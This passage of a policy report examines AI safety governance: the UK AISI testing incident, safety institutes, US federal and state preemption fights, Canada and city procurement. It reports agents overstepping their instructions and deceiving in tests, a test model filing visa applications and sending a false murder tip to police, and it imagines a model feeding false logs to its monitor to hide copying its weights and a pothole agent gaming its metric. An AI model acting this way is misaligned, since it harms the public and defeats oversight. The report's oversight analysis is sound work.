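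AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it describes as common practice in such evaluations. The agents had therefore not escaped. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, so that they wrongly appeared to require an agent to go beyond its instructions. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed for the intended solution. Their actions seem to have been aimed at completing the tasks, like the visa applications that an Anthropic test model filed.

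Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another and neither percentage is a reliable failure rate.

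Staff stopped the evaluations within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody noticed for up to three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Kahn argues for closer scrutiny of AISI because leading companies give it their models before release and other governments copy its methods, so a mistake there can spread. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, holds AISI responsible, rather than the developers, because it was running the operation, though he praises its candour. Some critics thought it obvious that the agents should not have had open internet access, particularly after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, according to Schneier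 on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A public tester needs to take some risks that a product team should not. A test range with no outside connection might never have revealed this behaviour, and AISI says it had not previously seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly without specific prompting. This justifies running the experiment, but it does not excuse the lack of supervision. AISI has promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. In October it published a follow-up on the alignment failures, and it planned an independent review by METR.

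These are good steps, but AISI investigated itself, decided what to publish and was still negotiating the scope of METR's review when it disclosed the incident. Governments would not be satisfied if a developer did the same. Britain could give an outside reviewer a standing right to see the full records of any serious testing incident, as Wählisch recommends for Germany. New institutes also need to budget for security from the start, because one that copied AISI's test without its security team might not have discovered the incident.

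### Singapore and the joint tests

Singapore has no company on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, but its institute has helped lead international testing. The institute is based at Nanyang Technological University rather than inside a ministry. In a joint exercise on AI agents, it led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while AISI led that on cybersecurity.

The strand that Singapore led covered nine languages and examined whether models were safe when acting as agents and how well models could judge an agent's behaviour. The second question matters because institutes increasingly rely on software to read transcripts. If an automated judge recognises a leaked bank record in an English conversation but misses it in a Malay one, the tested model will look safer in Malay than it is, and only someone who reads Malay is likely to notice. The participants treated the exercise mainly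 as a trial of testing methods, so its results would not support a ranking of models or languages.

Joint tests of this kind are the most useful thing the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has produced so far. They let a small institute contribute expertise in a language or a specialist field without building a full laboratory. By AISI's count, ten equivalent institutes existed before the network first met. Members still need each developer's permission to examine its closed models.

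The network's members also want different things from it. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. It may willingly share a method for testing agents but resist a common standard that would require American companies to pass the test.

### Does every country need an institute?

The argument that every country should have its own institute has two main premises. The first is that models behave differently in local languages and uses, so local people have to test them. The second is that a government can trust test results only if it employs experts who understand them.

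Language is a good reason to involve local testers, but the joint exercise shows that a country can contribute them to someone else's project. Some dangers also hardly depend on language. If a model can break into a common type of server, one competent test is useful to every country that uses such servers. Local uses are a better reason for a country to do its own testing, because nobody abroad will check whether a particular tax office's chatbot opens files without permission. That check requires a test of the finished system, which the tax office can authorise itself, rather than early access to a frontier model.

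The premise about trust is stronger. Pralle and colleagues argue that Germany will depend on what foreign partners choose to share until it has its own capacity, and that national security remains a national responsibility even inside the EU. The American centre's lack of new public reports supports their argument, since a government that had relied on those reports would now have to look elsewhere. Still, a ministry needs far fewer people to read an evaluation critically than to carry one out.

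Staffing is the most obvious obstacle. If all 195 governments in the Oxford index had an institute of AISI's size, they would need 19,500 technical specialists and nearly £13 billion a year. Few advocates want anything so large, but even small institutes would recruit from the same small group of specialists, and many of the best candidates would leave for countries or companies that pay more.

CEPA raises a second objection, that companies could face overlapping evaluations with confusing standards. Some overlap is useful, because a second team may find what the first missed. But since cheap tests can understate what a model can do, ten institutes with £1 million each might all miss a danger that one £10 million test would reveal. Institutes therefore have the most reason to pool money for the most expensive evaluations.

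Access to models is the hardest problem to solve with money. Pralle and colleagues warn that even Germany may struggle to get models before release, and a smaller market has less to offer a developer in return. A new institute could begin with models whose weights are public, as CAISSI did with GLM-5.2, and with systems that its country's ministries have bought. It would learn nothing directly about unreleased closed models, but it would examine software that the country's citizens may already use.

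Some countries can therefore do without a laboratory like AISI, but every government needs a few people of its own who can question a foreign evaluation and test the systems its offices rely on. They could work in an existing cybersecurity agency or a university, and a country with nobody to spare could share a team with its neighbours.

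## How national and state governments divide the work

In a federation, the constitution divides lawmaking between a national government and states or provinces, so one government may employ the engineers who can test a model while another has the power to fine its developer. The United States is the most important case because most frontier developers are based there and its states have passed binding laws on frontier models while Congress has not. The White House has tried to discourage the states from passing such laws and has made voluntary arrangements with the companies. Much of the dispute concerns preemption, in which national law displaces state or local law on the same matter.

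### Four tests for assigning a power

Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), a founding text in the economics of federations, favours local decisions where needs differ from place to place and the effects stay local. It favours central decisions where effects spill across borders or where doing something once is much cheaper. For alignment, this suggests asking where the harm from a misaligned system would fall, which government has the expertise, whether firms can avoid a rule by moving, and what problems differing rules would cause.

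Harm from a frontier model crosses state lines easily. During a Californian company's test, for example, a Claude model sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. If such harm is spread evenly across the country, California's legislators have a reason to count only the 12% or so that falls on Californians, while their state collects much of the industry's tax. California legislated first even though these incentives favor weak state law, so this reasoning is more useful for deciding which government should hold a power than for predicting which will use it.

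National and state governments have different expertise. Tests of AI systems for hacking or weapons skills draw on classified knowledge, which states mostly lack. But a state health department knows its hospitals, and would probably notice sooner than federal officials if a triage system began skipping a required check.

If a state's rule applies only to companies with headquarters there, firms can escape it by moving their headquarters. Escaping a rule that applies to every model offered to the state's residents means giving up those customers. A developer might give up Wyoming, which has fewer than 600,000 people, but is very unlikely to give up California or New York.

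The burden of inconsistent state rules depends on whether they only add paperwork or contradict each other. If each state's paperwork cost a developer $200,000 a year, all fifty states would cost $10 million, which is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.2% for one that earns $5 billion. Companies of that size can afford it. They have a better complaint when rules conflict, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. For instance, one state might require a model to report a user's planned crime while another forbids it.

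| Task | Where the harm falls | Who has the expertise | Can firms avoid a state's rule? | Cost of differing rules | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for hacking skills | Everywhere | National security agencies | Only by leaving the market | High, because good tests are expensive | National |
| Collecting incident reports | Often in several states | Both levels, in part | Only by leaving the market | Low if the forms match | National, with copies to states |
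| Rules for AI in a state's hospitals | Mostly in that state | State health officials | No | Low | State |

Few people would dispute the first and last rows. Incident reporting is harder to assign to one level of government, and Congress and the states are now fighting over it, along with audits and published safety plans.

### What Washington has done without Congress

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises its main parts: a task force to challenge state laws in court, a review to identify objectionable ones, and limits on some federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that do not comply. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the draft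 was to exempt state laws on child safety, most data centre infrastructure, and the state's own purchase and use of AI.

The order cannot repeal state laws. Under the American constitution a federal statute overrides state law, but a president's order can do so only with a statute behind it, so the task force has to challenge state laws in court. It could argue that a state law burdens trade between states, but the Supreme Court made such arguments harder in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it rejected a challenge to a Californian pork rule that fell mostly on farmers in other states. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected legal hurdles and called the order's full impact uncertain. The review is meant to identify state rules that require ideological bias or changes to truthful outputs,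 and the frontier safety laws require neither. The review also covers rules that may force developers to disclose or report information in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or of other parts of the constitution, so the reporting duties in frontier safety laws could become a target.

A second order, of 2 June 2026, directs federal officials to build a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". Public release may come later. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any reading that would create mandatory licensing.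 According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the framework could still become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

The order selects models by capabilities such as hacking, regardless of whether they follow instructions. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies receives the framework's details. State legislators who are told that Washington already tests for a danger therefore have no way to check.

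On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
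2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the problems are dealt with.

The accord is the closest thing the United States has to a federal alignment policy. It explicitly mentions alignment, and it covers training as well as release, which the EU's AI Act arguably does not. But every report under it goes no further than the company's own board. If the committee ignored its auditor, the accord would not require anyone to tell the government.

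Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord is consistent with both views, since it says that laws may eventually make sense. Within two weeks, White House officials were telling companies that reporting incidents was "not optional", so the administration seems to have decided that a moral commitment was not enough.

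### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the Korean Act. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

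New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to register, publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits can check whether a company does what its published framework promises, which the other two laws mostly leave unverified.

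A developer's revenue is an odd measure of how dangerous its models are. A new laboratory could have $3 billion from investors and a model trained with well over 10^26 operations, but no products and so no revenue. New York therefore could not fine it for failing to publish a framework, and in California it would have only the duties of a smaller developer. Legislators use revenue to spare start-ups the paperwork, which is reasonable for a firm that adapts somebody else's model but makes less sense for one that can pay for a frontier training run.

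### One incident, several deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model they use in-house has been sending false logs to the software that supervises it, hiding an attempt to copy the model's weights to an outside server. Nobody had designed a test to provoke this behavior, and nobody is hurt. Suppose also that both states would class it as a critical safety incident.

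| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, if there were an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | Tuesday 5 January, 9 a.m. |
| New York | 72 hours | Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. |
| California, otherwise | 15 days | Tuesday 19 January |

In practice, New York's deadline would determine when the company reports to both states. Once it has reported to New York on Thursday, it gains little by waiting another 12 days to report to California, and its lawyers may well send both states the same document. Illinois's audits would matter later, when an auditor could ask why the monitoring software had treated the logs as accurate.

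The definition of an incident matters more than the dates. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incident in the example probably qualifies because of the model's false logs. If the model had only got out of a test and broken into a company's server, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer, California would probably have had no right to a report. The 20 visa applications clearly would not have qualified.

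These deadlines also run from when the developer discovers the incident rather than when it happens, so a developer that monitors its models badly will seldom miss one. Anthropic's test model filed its first visa application in May, and the company found out in late September. A 72-hour rule would have brought the report forward by a week or two at most, and would not have shortened the four months in which nobody noticed.

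The table has no federal row because no federal law sets such a deadline. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would also allow 72 hours but impose much heavier fines. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. A company that reported on 23 January, 16 days after the 7 January deadline, could owe up to $16 million. But the bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January, the day before the imagined incident.

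### The case for a single federal rule

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) makes the usual case for preemption, that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. The premises of this argument are that state rules really differ, that complying with all of them is costly, and that the national government understands the dangers better than the states do.

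The first premise is weak for frontier safety. California, New York and Illinois have similar requirements, and where they differ in strictness, a company can follow the strictest everywhere. State laws on employment, chatbots and deepfakes do vary widely, but hardly any of them are alignment policy, and a law about catastrophic risk would not make them uniform.

Judging by the figures above, companies with revenue over $500 million can probably afford a good deal of duplicated paperwork. The burden could become serious if many more states imposed requirements, or if each state required its own audit by an auditor it had approved. A federal law could remove most of this burden by making every state accept the same form and audit, while leaving states the power to require them.

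The premise about expertise is true of tests for hacking and weapons, which supports giving those tests to federal agencies. But a state does not need classified knowledge to receive an incident report. The federal government would also have to pay for the expertise. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the first House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, about ten times its present budget.

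A better argument for preemption than cost is that if developers follow the strictest state's law everywhere, that state in effect legislates for the whole country. Voters in Ohio could end up living under New York's rules without having had any part in electing its governor. Another large state could use the same power to require something that people who like the result today would hate, such as a model that gives only approved answers about elections.

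### The case for letting states act

The simplest argument for state action is that states have passed AI laws and Congress has not. Congress has had chances to block the state laws, but senators voted 99 to 1 to strip an earlier moratorium on them from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The evidence suggests that state laws increase the pressure on Congress to legislate, although opponents could argue that they relieve it. According to LawAI, the reporting duties in the June House draft resemble those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and companies' dislike of a patchwork of state laws is one reason Congress is discussing the subject.

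Supporters also describe the states as laboratories that try out different rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU Act and voluntary company frameworks, uses this image and suggests that the results could serve as a blueprint for a federal law. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Lawmakers can learn from this which rules can pass, but nobody has shown that any of these laws makes a model safer, and catastrophes are too rare for a comparison of three similar statutes to settle the question. States can still learn smaller things from one another, such as whether a report written in 72 hours is too thin to use, or what an audit costs.

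The third argument is that states can act when the federal government will not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and described the states as a backstop. The federal testing centre's recent troubles may be a reason to want one.

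But states are a limited backstop. An attorney general in Illinois or New York depends on what the company discloses and has few staff who could tell whether a safety framework is sound or just well written. States can punish a false statement or a missed deadline quite well, but they will need an auditor or a federal laboratory to determine whether a model is aligned. This is a reason to combine state and federal oversight rather than choose between them, and the details of the federal proposals are largely about how to do so.

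### Three proposals in Congress

| Proposal | What it would introduce | State law it would displace | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Public frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Rules "specifically regulating the development" of models | Three years | Discussion draft, reworked into the July bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | No end date | Referred to two House committees |
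| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | State AI laws, to an extent not yet settled in public | Not public | No text published by mid-September |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft. The 269-page text covered a wide range of subjects, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce training and AI literacy among them. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call could find nothing in the text to distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have displaced a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but it left state laws on the use of AI in place. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also incorporated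 several existing bipartisan bills, including one to establish the federal testing centre in law.

The July bill is narrower and stronger. It would displace only state duties on developers in three areas, all related to catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and firms that use AI, their protections for children and control over their own purchasing. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the July bill the "strongest" AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption. An auditing group would be expected to favor a bill with many audit provisions, but the bill does preempt less state law than the June draft.

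#### What the FRONTIER Act offers in return

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. Everyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish information about each new model. Developers with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need continuous review by a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. These tiers cover some companies that state laws do not. For example, a developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have to publish a framework under the bill but not in New York.

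The bill also treats "loss of control" as a critical safety incident even if nobody is injured. It does not define the phrase, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers an agent that files visa applications. Still, the summer's breakouts would fit this wording much better than they fit SB 53. The duties extend to models that a company uses only in-house, which would avoid the problem the European Commission now faces.

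The largest addition would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on new findings. The company could get a hearing and go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the preemption clause targets. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a critic of the June draft, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a good test for such a bargain. Judged by its contents, the July bill passes this test because it gives developers less time to report than California does, requires yearly audits as Illinois does, and sets higher fines than California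 or New York.

#### Weak points in the bargain

The preemption clause bars states from adopting or enforcing anything that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new, or that a duty identical to the federal one adds no obligation. A judge would start with the clause's wording, although the sponsors plainly intend the clause to cover both duties.

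The clause would also take effect before many of the federal duties, because it has no starting date of its own and would apply on enactment. If a new Congress passed the same text and the president signed it on 1 March 2027, state frameworks and reporting rules could lapse that day. The channel for federal incident reports would not have to exist until 28 August, 180 days later, and the first federal frameworks and audits would not be due until 1 March 2028. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

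Under the bill, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue under the federal law themselves. Making their participation voluntary fits American constitutional law, since Congress may not order state officials to run a federal programme. This would preserve much of the backstop that states provide, because New York could sue a company over a late report if the justice department ignored it.

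But a state can enforce only the federal rules that exist, and a new under secretary of commerce would write them. That official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. The bill ties any increase to actual risk, and a court might strike down an abusive one. Even so, an administration could narrow the law if it disliked it but could not extend it to a small, efficient model it was worried about. The European Commission can designate models below its threshold, and Congress would do well to copy that power.

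For the same reason, dropping the June draft's three-year limit was probably a mistake. The best combination would be July's narrow scope with June's expiry date. States would hold off on their own rules while the federal system had a chance to work, and Congress would then have to show that it had worked. Congress could instead set a federal minimum that states may exceed. American health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, work this way. They override contrary state law except where it protects patients more strictly. A minimum protects best against federal neglect, but it lets the strictest state set the rule for everyone.

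#### Where the bills stand

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September. In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading separate talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of their plan, based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and one other person. Under the reported plan, developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain unsafe releases, which companies could challenge in federal court.

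The Senate plan might do more for alignment than the House bill because a duty of care covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but it would also leave companies less sure of what the law requires. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. One would need to know both to judge whether overriding the states is worthwhile.

### How Canada would divide the same work

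Under the American constitution, Congress can declare that its laws on trade between the states override state laws on the same subject. Canada's national parliament has less freedom, because the Constitution Act of 1867 gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights". That power covers most contracts and business within a province, and the courts have protected it.

In 2011 Canada's Supreme Court held that parliament could not create a single national securities regulator under the proposed law, because everyday regulation of brokers belonged to the provinces. The court did accept that risk to the financial system as a whole was a proper national concern. AI is a close parallel, so a national law on models that could cause a catastrophe would have a fairly strong constitutional basis, but one that also governed how clinics and employers use chatbots might not.

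Ten years later the same court upheld a national minimum price on carbon emissions. Among other things, it asked whether the provinces could deal with the problem alone and whether one province's refusal to act would harm people outside it. The judges were applying the first of the four tests above, which economists also use. The law also shows how a federal minimum works in practice, because the national scheme applied only in provinces whose own pricing was too weak.

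Canadian courts set aside a provincial law on the same subject as a national law only if nobody can obey both or if the provincial law frustrates the national law's purpose. A 72-hour reporting rule in Québec could therefore probably coexist with a 15-day national rule, since a company could obey both by reporting within 72 hours. In the United States, a similar pair of state and national rules would both remain in force only if Congress allowed it.

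Canada has not had to settle how its federal and provincial governments would divide the regulation of frontier models. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Québec's rules on automated decisions concern the use of personal data. Few frontier developers are based in Canada, so the provinces also have less to regulate than California does. A province that wanted safer models would have more influence over what its hospitals and schools buy than over how developers in San Francisco train them.

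## What cities and local governments can do

Cities have even less say than states and provinces over how developers train their models. They mostly deal with the results, because they buy AI systems, use them to provide services and are affected by their errors. Liu (2026), in *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI*, read 24 public AI policies from large American cities and found that nearly all cover only the government's own use of AI. The exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which applies to employers and employment agencies. A policy for a city's own staff would not have helped Philadelphia in July 2026, because the city wasn't using the model that misled its police. Anthropic was testing it.

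### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported an invented sighting in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open murder cases. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms altogether.

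The model left the name and contact fields blank, which the form allowed. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials haven't explained why, so the city may have been lucky. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Officers searched their own records for it only after that.

The police therefore did not know the tip was false for 81 days, 72 before Anthropic noticed and nine after. They called the delay "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it told them as soon as it had finished its technical review, but points out that the company shut down the test on the day it found the tip. A full explanation may well take nine days, but a short warning that the tip was false could have been sent sooner, and any detectives working on it would have needed that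 warning at once.

Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task. That is plausible, and it would make this a milder failure than a deliberate attempt to deceive, but the police would have read the same words either way.

### Which government could have done something?

Anthropic was in the best position to prevent the tip, but a better instruction might not have been enough. In a related test, Novaknown reports, the company told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times Claude submitted them anyway because it expected another confirmation page. Software that blocks the action is safer. Anthropic has since built such software, and in the company's tests it blocked the action in every case from the October report, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), which quotes the report at length. Anthropic already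 knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence of how well the software will handle new ones.

A national or state government could require such blocking whenever a developer tests agents on live websites. Philadelphia could hardly enforce that rule against a company in San Francisco, but it can change its own tip form. A confirmation page might have helped in the related test, but probably not in this case, since nobody had told the model to stop. The city could also require a name and phone number, but witnesses to a murder often have good reasons to stay anonymous, and the police might lose more real tips than false ones.

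The city was even less able to detect the incident. A detective who opened the tip would have seen a vague, anonymous statement that any resident could have written. Anthropic had the transcript, but it had started its review with cybersecurity tests and left supposedly low-risk ones until later. A federal office that collected reports from many agencies might notice patterns that no single recipient can. The State Department received most of the visa applications from Anthropic's test model while the tip sat in Philadelphia's spam folder, and neither agency had any reason to contact the other.

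Such an office could also pass on technical details in confidence. Anthropic notified each agency involved but did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but a town that uses the same form software as one of these organisations would not learn this from the report.

The White House's task force told Anthropic to be open immediately with "the entities involved" and the public, and warned all AI companies that it would not tolerate delay, according to the full statement that Curi and colleagues published. For a city, this is better than the state reporting laws, which send reports to state offices. But a deadline that runs from discovery has the same weakness here as in the visa case. A 72-hour limit would have saved only six of the 81 days, and only governments with authority over the developer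 can require the monitoring that might have shortened the rest. Criminal law doesn't fill the gap, because false reporting is generally a crime only if someone knows the report is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew the report existed.

### What a city can put in a contract

A city has more control over the systems it buys. Suppose a city buys an AI agent to handle pothole complaints and judges it by how many it closes each week. The agent starts marking new complaints as duplicates, because that closes them faster than arranging a repair. This is specification gaming, and five contract terms would help the city deal with it.

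| Term | What the supplier agrees to | Use in the pothole case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A trial on the city's old complaints, repeated after major updates | Staff compare closed complaints with repair records |
| Logging | A record of every action, open to the city | Staff see which complaints the agent called duplicates |
| Human review | A pause before listed actions until an employee approves | A clerk checks each duplicate before the complaint closes |
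| Incident notice | A prompt warning about unintended actions, including at other customers | The city hears that the agent did this in another town |
| Right to stop | A shutdown at any time without a penalty | Complaints go back to the clerks |

Human review needs the most careful drafting. In 2023 Boston told its staff to check any work they had produced with AI. *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* (Klaus and Polsky, 2023) includes this among its examples, which date from when cities mainly used chatbots to draft text. An employee can correct a memo before sending it, but a check cannot prevent an action that an agent has already taken. Nashville's policy suits agents better. According to Liu, it prohibits fully automated decisions that may substantially affect residents unless there is meaningful human oversight. A supplier could still argue that a decision about one pothole does not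 substantially affect residents, so the contract should list the actions that need approval. The list has to be short, because a clerk who must approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will soon stop reading them.

A city will also be reluctant to use its right to switch the agent off if it has dismissed the clerks who used to handle complaints.

### Working through an incident clause

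Cities don't have to draft all this from nothing. San José started the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that shares policy templates. They include a fact sheet on which a supplier describes how its system works and a model agreement for suppliers to sign. A city that adapted such an agreement might begin with a clause like this invented one:

> The supplier shall notify the city within 72 hours of learning that the system has acted outside its permissions.

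This deadline also starts only when the supplier discovers the problem. The city should instead have it start when the supplier learned of the problem or should have learned of it from its logs. If that wording had applied to Anthropic, Philadelphia could have argued that the 72 hours began well before 28 September.

The term "the system" is also a problem because it covers only the product the city bought. The Philadelphia tip came from a developer's own test, so the clause would not have applied even if the police had used Claude every day. The city could instead ask for notice about any AI system the supplier operates that acts on the city's websites or accounts. A large supplier might resist, but this request is narrower than a promise to report everything.

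A clause that covered only actions "outside its permissions" would miss the pothole agent, which had permission to mark duplicates and used it dishonestly. The clause also needs to cover work that the system falsely reports as done. The city should attach a list of what the agent is for and what it may do, or the two sides will argue about what was intended. Gilbert and Rutner, in *AI of, by, and for the People*, propose a similar division of labour for AI in general, in which the public decides how a system should work and the company is responsible for making it work that way. This division suits cities because they can specify what they want from a model but can't retrain it.

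With these changes, the clause would read:

> The supplier shall notify the city within 72 hours after it learns, or should have learned from its logs, that any AI system it operates has acted on the city's websites or accounts without permission, or has falsely reported work as done.

The hardest problem is that many cities buy from small software firms that build their products on a frontier developer's model. The firm can report what its own logs contain, but it knows about the developer's tests only if the developer tells it. The city can require the firm to ask the developer for a matching promise, but the developer may refuse. The contract also needs a consequence for late notice, such as a lower fee or a right to cancel. Without one, it will be as hard to enforce as the White House's statement.

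### Have suppliers changed their products?

There is little evidence that local governments have changed suppliers' products. Gilbert and Rutner credit the coalition with uniting local agencies and helping them press suppliers for more openness, but they don't name a product that changed as a result. They also aren't neutral, since Rutner works for San José and Gilbert runs Hortus AI, which offers tools for the kind of public involvement they recommend.

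The claim that local governments can make AI systems safer through their purchasing is plausible but so far unproven. San José publishes an inventory of its AI tools with their functions and technical details. This shows that a city can make such information public, but not that anyone built a better tool as a result. Long Beach has gone further and banned specific products, including DeepSeek and the transcription service Otter.ai, over transparency, privacy and security concerns. Such bans might eventually provide better evidence, because researchers could check whether a company changed its product to get a ban lifted.

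### Small buyers with few engineers

A right to inspect logs is of little use to a city with no staff who can read them. Gilbert and Rutner write that local governments are losing skilled staff and are held back by rigid pay. In a 2024 survey cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity*, six in ten public sector professionals said the AI skills gap was their biggest obstacle to using AI tools.

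Cities also have little bargaining power with large AI developers. A city that spends $200,000 a year with a developer that has $5 billion in revenue provides 0.004% of its income. If 500 such cities bought together, they would provide 2%, which is enough to get a meeting but perhaps not to get the model changed. Cities have much more influence over a software firm with $20 million in revenue. At the same level of spending, one city provides 1% of that firm's income, and 20 cities provide 20%. Joint purchasing is therefore more likely to change the product built around a model, including its logs, permissions and off switch, than the model itself. Such changes are useful because they limit the damage when the model misbehaves.

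Klaus and Polsky already listed joint purchasing among city practices in 2023. It can also help suppliers, who can answer one set of questions instead of 500. The risk is that every member repeats any mistake in the shared terms, as would happen if they all copied the first version of the clause above.

American cities also share authority with county and state governments. Police often answer to the city, health services to the county and courts to the state, so a mayor may have no say over a hospital's triage software. State legislatures can also override local ordinances. A city faces less legal risk when it sets conditions on the AI it buys than when it tries to regulate every AI agent within its limits, although the state may restrict its purchasing rules too.

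#### A federal grant for local skills

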